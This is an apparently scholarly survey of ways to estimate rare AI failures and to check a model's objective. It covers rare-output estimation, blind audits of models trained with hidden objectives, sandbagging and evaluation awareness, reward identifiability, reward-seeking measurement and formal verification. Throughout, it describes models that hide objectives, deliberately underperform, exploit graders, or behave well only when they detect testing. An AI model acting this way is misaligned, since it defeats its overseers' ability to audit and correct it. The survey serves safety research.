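Counting failures is an inefficient way to estimate the probability of rare ones, because almost every test has the same uninformative result. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, studies other ways to estimate such probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial distributions of input text. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 tokens that the model would output with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They knew these probabilities from running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method had to estimate them using no more than 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in plain sampling.

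One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target token more likely and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original, and it produces the token, it counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to steer towards inputs more likely to produce the token. The method fails if the search never finds an input that produces the token.

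The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding an input that makes the model produce the token. The main version records the model's activations just before the output for 65,536 ordinary inputs. It splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. For the estimate to be unbiased, the two parts must be independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

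Importance sampling did best, followed by this recombination method. But many of the raw estimates were zero, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, rescored the methods without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. They also tried a method that splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. It repeatedly raises a threshold, keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, and generates variations on them. If one in ten activations passes each of nine thresholds, the estimate is one in a billion.

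When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat recombination on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. Recombination did better when underestimates counted much more, because its errors were mostly overestimates, which a safety auditor might well prefer. None of these estimates comes with a bound on its error, so an auditor can't use them as certificates. They also all concern single tokens from very small models.

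Wu and Hilton suggest using such methods on a model that behaves well only when it appears to be in training. Auditors would define a distribution that gives every possible deployment input a nonzero probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. Srivastava's passive bound concerns auditors who see only outputs, so it does not apply to methods that use activations. But these methods would have to distinguish an extremely small probability from zero, and the experiments did not test probabilities below one in a billion.

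Later work from the same organisation, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), does prove a theorem, but for a much simpler problem. It estimates the average output of basic neural networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm works out the distribution of activations one layer at a time, using its mean, covariance and similar higher-order quantities, without running the network on any inputs. For a network of fixed depth and width n, reaching a small enough error e takes time proportional to n/e², compared with n²/e² for sampling.

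Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on rare events, in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the typical error was under 30 per cent of the true probability for events as rare as one in 570,000. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about one in 50 million. But the theorem bounds an average over random weights, so it does not cover a particular network or a trained one. They think a method for trained networks will probably require access to the networks' training history.

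### Forecasting from near misses

For large language models, Jones and colleagues instead use a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. The model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that got a harmless answer once might get a harmful one on another attempt. Even small elicitation probabilities add up over a large deployment.

Their method forecasts how high the largest elicitation probabilities will be in a deployment, in three steps:

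1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set of 100 to 1,000.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the straight line it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast elicitation probability is about 0.2 per cent for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000.

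Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using queries that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute. Forecasts of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average error in the forecast probability was 5 percentage points.

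These forecasts are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they are a weak guarantee because they are wrong by more than a factor of ten in over a quarter of cases. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

The method needs near misses to forecast rare failures. Srivastava's unsafe model produces none, because its elicitation probabilities are the same as the safe model's on every query without a trigger. A test set without triggers therefore produces the same forecast for both models.

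### Blind audits of planted objectives

All the methods described so far require auditors to know which failure they are looking for. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that audited the model found this objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

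In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours are habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, and others are more like objectives, such as getting users emotionally attached. Two of the four models learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all four not to confess, using two different methods. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

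With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a helper model to write many fragments of plain text, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format. Tools that gave access to the model's internals did worse. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models with the more effective training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. When it audited a model that faked solutions to impossible coding problems, one tool showed features related to competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

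In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether human auditors could identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. Two of the five models did so, and the other three had harmless quirks meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors classified one model correctly when they were not allowed to train the models, and two when they were. Tossing a coin for each model would classify 2.5 correctly on average.

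These numbers don't measure the error rate for hidden objectives that arise naturally in training. Even for planted objectives, human audits have tiny samples. If the four teams in the 2025 audit had been equally capable and independent, three successes would be compatible with any success rate from 19 to 99 per cent. Taylor and colleagues state that their ten models, including the practice round, and one team of auditors are too few for any statistical guarantee.

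More audits would narrow that range, but only for planted objectives. An error rate applies to the population that the sample came from, and nobody has a sample of naturally misaligned models whose objectives are known. Planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones, since narrow training tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's representations, or harder, since the people who plant them can train the model to fool auditors. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of training and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours. If the method of planting makes that much difference, there is little basis for extrapolating from planted objectives to natural ones.

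Even if these rates did carry over, finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose an auditor initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10 per cent, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still 4.5 per cent if such audits detect hidden objectives 58 per cent of the time, and 8 per cent if they detect them 22 per cent of the time. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors initially raised false alarms on all three harmless models.

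### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may also behave differently because it has noticed signs of a test, which is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It uses 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from deployment. A model answers up to five questions about whether each transcript comes from a test, and the transcript's score is the share of answers that classify it as a test. The researchers choose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one can be close to useless on another.

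The measure is the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random deployment transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' series, the newest model did best. Stronger models have come out since and are probably better at distinguishing test transcripts from deployment ones.

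Some of this ability may come from recognising the style of the AI model in the transcript. The identity of the model that produced a deployment transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and every model rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The benchmark measures what models can do when asked, but a model may not consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues cite separate evidence on both points. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later on. In other experiments, when researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested, its safety-related behaviour changed.

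The rule for clean records assumes that a test case is as likely to produce a failure as a deployment case. If the model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, this assumption is false even when the tests are independent and their topics match real use exactly. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because they contain the same signs.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's score for how real a case seems follows a normal distribution, with the same spread for tests and deployment but a higher average for deployment. Suppose the model misbehaves only when the score exceeds a threshold that one test in 1,000 would exceed. If the model distinguishes tests from deployment as well as Claude Opus 4.6, it would misbehave in about 9 per cent of real cases. If it does so only as well as the weakest models in the benchmark, the figure would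 be about 2 per cent. Either model would have a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests. With a slightly higher threshold, it would usually pass them and still misbehave in many real cases. In Srivastava's terms, signs of deployment are a trigger with a small ε and a much larger δ.

Auditors could instead sample from deployment, so that the test matches actual use as long as conditions stay the same. But any failures they find will already have happened, which is acceptable only where the stakes are low, as in the safety case of Buhl and colleagues.

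### Audits and the five assumptions

Blind audits are the only method here that gives direct evidence about whether a model has an objective. If auditors find an objective and then confirm it with new predictions about the model's behaviour, that is good evidence that the model has it, at least in the behavioural sense. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model has none.

On the other four assumptions, clean records and monitor thresholds have the same limits as average bounds, because they measure behaviour on one distribution and take the definition of failure as given. Low probability estimation might extend them to much rarer failures, but only on the same distribution, and even a perfect record would not show which objective the model has. Evaluation awareness is a further problem for persistence, because a model can behave differently once the signs of testing are gone,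 even if nobody retrains it.

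## Whether behaviour can reveal which objective a model has

Audits suffer from small samples and from tests that differ from real use. Suppose neither were a problem, and an observer could watch a model in its training environment until they knew its policy there exactly. An objective is identifiable if the observer could use this evidence to distinguish it from every other objective. More often, several objectives fit the evidence equally well and form an equivalence class. Some of these classes are harmless because all their objectives would lead to the same behaviour in other environments too, but others contain objectives that would lead to different behaviour as soon as the environment changed.

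### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward from the behaviour of an agent that maximises it. A reward of zero in every state is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes the full set of candidate rewards when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each choice the agent makes gives a linear inequality, because the features that follow from the chosen action must be worth at least as much as those that follow from any other. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the consistent reward set. This set always contains zero, and doubling any reward in it gives another member. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under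 which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this only breaks ties, since the observed behaviour is not evidence for that reward over the others in the set.

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that always acts optimally. If it makes worse mistakes less often, the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward that mistake loses. In 2022 Joar Skalse and others worked out what remains ambiguous about the reward for many kinds of data. Two kinds of change to the reward can't be detected from the behaviour of such a noisy agent, even with unlimited data and a known level of noise.

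The first is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along any route these added terms cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state, so potential shaping never changes which policy is best, even if the environment starts to respond differently to the agent's actions.

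The second change moves reward between the random outcomes of an action without altering the average. Suppose a robot can walk away or press a button that drops a red ball half the time and a blue ball the other half. Reward A gives 1 for a red ball and 0 for a blue one, and reward B gives the reverse. Both give 0.3 for walking away. Pressing is worth 0.5 on average under either reward, so the robot will press the button whichever reward it has. A noisy robot will sometimes walk away, but equally often under A and B, so watching either robot for any length of time can't reveal which reward it has.

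Then somebody refills the machine with red balls only. A robot with goal A keeps pressing, since 1 is more than 0.3, while a robot with goal B walks away. Offering the robot a choice between a red ball and a blue one before the refill would have shown which goal it had, so the ambiguity depends on the kind of data as well as the amount.

### Goals and mistakes

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption. They described an agent as a reward paired with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. A mouse that always runs to the cheese might want cheese and plan well. It might instead want to avoid cheese but always choose the worst action for that goal, or it might want nothing and run there out of habit. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that would produce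 that policy from that reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Any program for a sensible pair of planner and reward can be used to compute the policy. A few more lines turn a program for the policy into a program for a strange pair, such as a perfect planner whose reward is 1 for doing exactly what the policy does and 0 for anything else. The shortest program for a strange pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for a sensible one, and may be shorter.

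A mouse that loves cheese and plans well makes the same moves, given any history, as a mouse that hates cheese and plans perversely. Someone who only needs to predict the mouse can ignore the difference, but someone who wants to help it has to know which objective it has. Developers who infer the intended objective from human behaviour also have to know what people want, so they need assumptions about how people err, which they can't get from the behaviour itself.

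### Objectives that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the idea of identifiability to safety testing. A hypothesis here is a full account of how a model behaves on every history, perhaps by way of an objective. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a test if they give the same probability to every record the test could produce. The theorem makes three assumptions:

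1. The evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
2. A policy may depend on a signal correlated with being tested.
3. Two hypotheses lead to the same behaviour on the tested histories and to different behaviour on others.

It concludes that no test limited to those histories can identify which hypothesis is true. The records are the same under both, as they are for Srivastava's safe and unsafe models when the test contains no trigger, so no way of analysing them can tell the two hypotheses apart.

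The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption. It never needs the second, since two policies that ignore every sign of testing can still agree on a finite set of histories and differ elsewhere. The signal makes such pairs much easier to construct, because a policy that responds to it can misbehave on requests almost identical to those in the test. The theorem does not establish how often training produces the worse policy in such a pair.

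In Santos-Grueiro's illustration, an agent crosses a grid with deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 simulated test runs, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

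A language model can also be trained to have a policy of this kind. Santos-Grueiro produced a version of Llama-3.2-3B that gave one prescribed answer to every new prompt marked as a test and a different one to every new prompt marked as real use. But the behaviour was brittle. With reworded markers, the model gave the prescribed answer in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases, and it almost never switched to the deployment answer.

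The same paper has a more hopeful result. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the setting (test or deployment, equally likely) and everything the model can observe. The probability of any output then differs between the two settings by at most

√(2I).

If the model can't tell the settings apart at all, I is zero and its behaviour must be the same in both. But the bound guarantees a difference of at most one percentage point only if I is at most 0.00005. Even the models that were worst at recognising tests in EvalDetectBench would have an I of about 0.11, if their scores follow normal distributions. The bound would then allow a difference of up to 47 percentage points.

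### Predicting choices in a new environment

An observer who can't identify the objective might still be able to predict some of the model's behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, using assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the AI system acts as if it maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model of the world, that the observer knows the utility, and that the system's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment.

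The main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Half of these recover on A, and all recover on B. Of the other 60 per cent, a third recover on either treatment. The system is then used on patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure.

The system could believe that, with the second drug, none of the patients in the 60 per cent group would recover on A and two thirds would recover on B. B would then work for 80 per cent of all patients and A for 20 per cent. Or it could believe that all of that group would recover on A and none on B, so A would work for 80 per cent of all patients and B for 40 per cent. Both beliefs fit everything that happened in training, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

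Patients who already had good blood pressure make up 40 per cent of the total, and B does 50 points better among them, which adds 20 percentage points to its overall advantage. The other 60 per cent of patients could add or subtract up to 60 points. Based on the information available to the system, B's overall advantage could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 points.

More generally, let q be the share of training cases that already met the new condition, and let g be the difference in success rates between the two treatments among those cases. If the choice of treatment doesn't affect q, the observer can rule out the worse treatment exactly when

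qg > 1 − q.

Since g can't be more than 1, this requires q to exceed one half. If g is 0.5, q must exceed two thirds. So a condition that was absent from most of training can leave the choice open even when the observer knows the utility and has unlimited data.

Bellot and colleagues also show that training in several environments, each with part of the new situation, narrows the range of possibilities. If the system knows that something has changed but not how, an observer can't rule anything out. Behaviour also can't show whether the system regards its decisions as fair, in the sense that a person's prospects would be the same if they belonged to another group. With utility measured from 0 to 1, the possible values for the difference in prospects, as the system sees it, always span a full unit and include zero.

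The treatments' success rates partly constrain what a system can believe about harm. A patient counts as harmed by B if B fails and A would have worked. The paper's formula for the proportion of patients harmed is wrong, since it gives 1 when both treatments always work and nobody is harmed. The correct proportion is at least A's success rate minus B's, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of A's success rate and B's failure rate. In the example, A works for 40 per cent of the training patients and B for 60 per cent, so a system that prefers B might believe that B harms nobody, or that it harms 40 per cent of patients.

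All of this assumes that the utility is known, but with a learned objective the utility is in doubt. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider a system that has learned its own proxy for health. If the proxy can be anything, behaviour rules out no choice. Suppose instead that the proxy counts as healthy at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the official measure. The lower limit on B's advantage is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1, or −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the utility is known. This limit is a product of two probabilities minus 1, so it can never rise above zero. Even perfect agreement about healthy patients can't rule out a choice by itself, because the proxy might also count every patient on treatment A as healthy. The observer also needs to know how the proxy classifies patients who are unhealthy by the official measure.

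### When a short test is enough

Behaviour can reveal more about an objective when more is known about the form the objective takes. Brown and colleagues wanted a small set of questions that would verify the alignment of any robot. They assumed that the robot is rational and that its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human tester's, though the weights may differ.

The robot counts as aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it, including very bad ones. The condition can be written as a list of inequalities on the robot's reward weights. Many of these follow from others, so the tester can leave them out.

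Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The slow route delivers two parcels and breaks nothing, the medium route delivers three parcels and breaks one vase, and the fast route delivers five parcels and breaks two vases. The human values a delivered parcel at 1 and a broken vase at −4, so the slow route is best. Assume the robot also values a parcel at 1. It prefers the slow route to the fast one only if it counts a broken vase as worse than losing 1.5 parcels. It prefers the slow route to the medium one if it counts a broken vase as worse than losing one parcel. Its choice between the slow and fast routes is therefore enough to show whether it would pick the slow route from all three.

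The test question doesn't determine the robot's weights. A robot that gives a broken vase a weight of −2 would pass, but it would take a new route with five parcels and one broken vase, which the human would not. The test certifies behaviour only for the environment it was built for. Brown and colleagues also show that, if testers can design the environments, they can verify alignment across an infinite family of environments by observing the robot's policy in two of them. The number of queries this takes is constant, whereas learning the robot's reward from scratch would take more queries as the required accuracy increases.

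A tester can verify a robot's objective exactly if they can ask for its weights, its rewards in particular states, the values it expects, or its preferences between whole sequences of events, but not if they can ask only which action it would take.

This is a real guarantee about an objective, and it takes little effort to obtain. It depends on the first and third of the five assumptions, that the robot has an objective and that its behaviour follows from it, and on having the right list of features. If the list for CoinRun included both the coin and the right-hand wall, one level with the coin on the left would distinguish the two goals. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, and a model's answers about its own preferences may not match its behaviour.

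### Changing what the model believes

Testers can also separate two objectives by changing what the model believes about the task, without changing the task itself. The experiments on o3 did this by leading the model to believe that the grader rewards one thing and the developers want another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasons for this design and how it was checked.

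Telling a model in its prompt what the grader likes is unreliable, because a capable model may not believe it or may take it for a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 took it for a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents instead. But if they taught a model only one belief this way, the change in its behaviour would be hard to interpret. If a model starts to write list comprehensions (a compact way to write loops in Python) after reading that graders reward them, it may be seeking reward, it may have concluded that users like them, or the training may have made it more likely to use them just by mentioning them.

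So the researchers trained two copies. One read that the grader prefers feature f and the developers prefer the opposite, and the other read the reverse. The grader gap is

rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second.

Both sets of documents mention both features, so a general increase in salience cancels out. Suppose the grader's preference moves the rate of f up or down by g, and the developers' preference moves it up or down by d. The gap is then 2(g − d), which shows which party influences the model more. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or that it follows both equally.

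On the promise-breaking task described earlier, the gap was 16 percentage points for the early copy of o3 and 78 for the late one. On coding style, gaps between other parties, such as users and the developers, stayed near zero throughout training, so the model probably had not just become more obedient to whoever the documents mentioned.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

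These checks are better evidence about an objective than any score on ordinary tests, because the two rival goals predict different results and the experimenters knew the right answer in advance. The checks still leave more than one objective that fits the results, though fewer than ordinary tests do. A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid being modified while it pursues something else. Højmark and colleagues point out that their definition of reward-seeking covers both. The two motives would produce different behaviour once the grader no longer had power over the model, but changing the model's beliefs about what the grader prefers does not test for that. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given set of tasks, so a large gap in coding may not carry over to ordinary chat.

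### What training favours

If two objectives fit all the data, the data cannot change the odds between them. Knowledge of how training works might change those odds, but PAC-Bayes bounds don't use that knowledge.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow a formula from evolutionary biology. Let s be the score for some trait of an answer, such as flattery, and let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

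Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two, as long as the score depends only on the text of the prompt and answer. If 20 per cent of answers are flattering and an update makes them 1.5 times as likely on average, the covariance is 0.1 and the share rises to 30 per cent. The reward need not mention flattery. It only has to favour answers that happen to be flattering.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is correct more often than a random guess, so a model that is bad at arithmetic gets more reward by following hints. The formula's predictions closely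 matched the measured change in how strongly wrong hints swayed the answers.

However, the formula is an identity, true of any update, and computing ω requires the model from after the update. It accounts for a change that has happened. To forecast one, developers need something they can measure beforehand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two such quantities, the fraction π of answers that show a behaviour and their average advantage Ā, which is how much better they score than other answers to the same prompts. Each batch of training adds to the behaviour's log-weight an amount proportional to

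π × Ā.

A behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of answers initially grows a tenth as fast as an equally rewarded one that appears in 10 per cent. A similar equation for the reward itself, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, so they explained about 62 per cent of the variation.

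These forecasts concern traits that people have thought to measure. Reward-seeking is harder to measure, but there are reasons to expect training to favour it. A trick that works on one kind of task increases reward only on that task, whereas working out what the grader wants can increase reward on all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of this effect, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, it can dominate by the end if training is varied enough. This is awkward for developers because variety is also the standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Adding levels with moved coins removes the goal of running right, but may not remove the goal of pleasing the grader.

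Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a common framework for such arguments. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several training pipelines. If it works for traits such as deception, developers could identify the pressure responsible and change it, instead of training against the behaviour it produces.

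These results do not guarantee that a model has a particular objective. The correlation of 0.79 comes with no stated probability of error for the next model, and several objectives could produce a trait such as following hints. But a theory of training could justify considering one objective more likely than another even if both would produce the same behaviour in every test, which further testing of the same kind could not do.

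### If only behaviour matters

A sceptic may reply that the search is misguided. A model harms people through its actions, so if two objectives always lead to the same actions, it makes no difference which one the model has.

This is correct as far as it goes, and it makes several of the ambiguities irrelevant. We don't need to know whether a reward includes potential shaping, or whether the mouse loves cheese and acts competently or hates cheese and acts perversely. It also answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that there may be no fact about what a system really wants, because Bellot and colleagues attribute beliefs and goals to a system only to describe and predict its behaviour, and make no claim about what goes on inside it.

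But the reply holds only if the two objectives agree on every history the model will meet, and the evidence covers only the histories it has already met. The two robots at the ball machine behaved identically until the refill. Even someone who cared only about their behaviour would have wanted to know beforehand which robot would keep pressing. Predicting that requires an assumption about how behaviour extends to new cases, such as "it will keep pressing buttons" or "it wants red balls", and the records fit both equally well.

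Developers do not need to predict what a model will do if they can wait and see, as in the low-stakes setting of Buhl and colleagues. In other settings, treating the objective as only a summary of behaviour makes the first of the five assumptions much easier to accept, because any policy has some summary of that kind. It does not make it easier to accept the second assumption, that the objective is close to the intended one on every history. That assumption becomes a claim about what the model would do on histories nobody has observed, which its behaviour in training does not settle.

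## Formal proofs about a whole model

Two models with different weights can behave identically in every test. A model's weights and the code that runs them determine what it does on every input, including inputs nobody has tried, so a checker that reads them might settle questions that testing leaves open. Engineers already use such checkers to prove things about some ordinary programs. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that nobody can do the same for advanced AI in general, drawing on theorems about computation that go back to the 1930s.

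### An agent that waits for a program to stop

Nayebi's corrigibility theorems assume that nobody has overwritten the agent's utilities. Proposition 4 addresses the case where somebody may have done so. It states that no single algorithm can determine in finite time, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has some chance of ever violating corrigibility.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. Suppose a program D could determine, for any program, whether it eventually stops. Then somebody could write a program P that runs D on P's own code, loops forever if D outputs "stops", and stops if D outputs "runs forever". D is wrong about P in both cases, so no such D exists.

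The rest of the argument turns a question about stopping into a question about safety:

1. Suppose a checker V could decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent might ever misbehave.
2. Take any program P. Write an agent that runs P internally, one step at a time, and does nothing else. If P stops, the agent takes a forbidden action, such as disabling the off-switch.
3. Put this agent in an environment where nothing else happens.
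4. The agent misbehaves exactly when P stops, so V's answer about the agent also tells us whether P stops.
5. V would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This proof is correct. Corollary 1 extends it to agents and checkers that can both consult an oversight protocol such as debate, but the corollary's description of the problem's difficulty has the unsafe and safe agents mixed up. The difference matters because running an agent can confirm that it is unsafe but never that it is safe.

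Proposition 4 rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right, but not one that sometimes returns "don't know". Such a checker can accept an agent whose code has no way to reach the off-switch, and decline to accept the agent that waits for P.

The proposition also depends on unlimited memory. A deterministic program on a computer with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, a checker could run the program until one of these happens, but one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, so this would take too much computation to be practical.

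### A finite horizon

In Proposition 5, Nayebi considers only the first H steps and calls an agent and its environment safe if the probability of a violation in those steps is exactly zero. The verifier simulates many runs, adds random noise to each result for privacy, and outputs "safe" if the average is below one quarter. Nayebi concludes that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether a pair is safe.

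The proof does not establish this. An agent that misbehaves in one run in 100 is unsafe by the definition, but its average would be about 0.01, so the verifier would almost certainly pass it.

More runs or a lower threshold would not fix the proof. Suppose an agent picks random true or false values for 100 variables and disables the off-switch only if they satisfy a particular logical formula. If exactly one combination of values satisfies it, the agent misbehaves about once in 10³⁰ runs. Deciding whether the probability is exactly zero means deciding whether the formula has a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for every formula. If Proposition 5 were true, there would be a fast randomised method for this problem and thousands of equivalent ones, and few computer scientists believe such a method exists.

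Simulated runs can still support a weaker claim, that the failure rate is below a chosen level, as any clean test record can. This assumes that the verifier has the environment as a program and can run it for H steps. That is plausible for a coding agent in a closed sandbox, but not for a chatbot, whose environment includes its users.

Nayebi also states that developers need not disclose their weights to the verifier. But in the proof, the verifier runs the whole test itself, which requires a copy of the agent.

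### How hard real networks are to check

A neural network always finishes processing a single input, so the halting problem does not arise. Verification means deciding whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output, which is difficult because there are so many possible inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and others proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose units compute max(0, x). A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

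We can see why by turning a logical formula into a network. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, such as "a or b or not c", add

min(1, a + b + (1 − c)),

which is 1 if at least one part is true. Then, for every input x, subtract min(x, 1 − x), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. ReLU units can compute both kinds of term. If the formula has m clauses, the output reaches m only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Proving that the output always stays below m therefore means proving that the formula has no solution.

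According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), verification is NP-complete even with only four units per layer, if the network can be deep enough. However, NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the best tools in the 2026 verification competition settled most of the cases they were given.

Transformers can be much harder to verify. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study simplified transformers in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. Deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs is equally hard. Unlike NP-completeness, EXPSPACE-completeness is known to rule out any algorithm that is fast in every case.

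The reason is that the shortest input a small transformer accepts can be enormous. In one of the paper's examples, the input must list the blocks 0000, 0001 and so on to 1111, in order, each followed by a symbol and a separator. The shortest acceptable input has 96 characters. With 20-digit binary numbers, it would have 23 million. Bergsträßer and colleagues then require the input to record a long computation, which raises the shortest length to something like 2 to the power of 2ᴺ for a transformer whose size grows only modestly with N. If N is 10, that length is a 309-digit number.

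A deployed language model never receives such an input, because its context window limits input length. Within a window of, say, a million tokens, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the model on it, so the problem is again in NP. The problem may still be far too hard to solve in practice, but that does not follow from the EXPSPACE result.

### No certificate for alignment?

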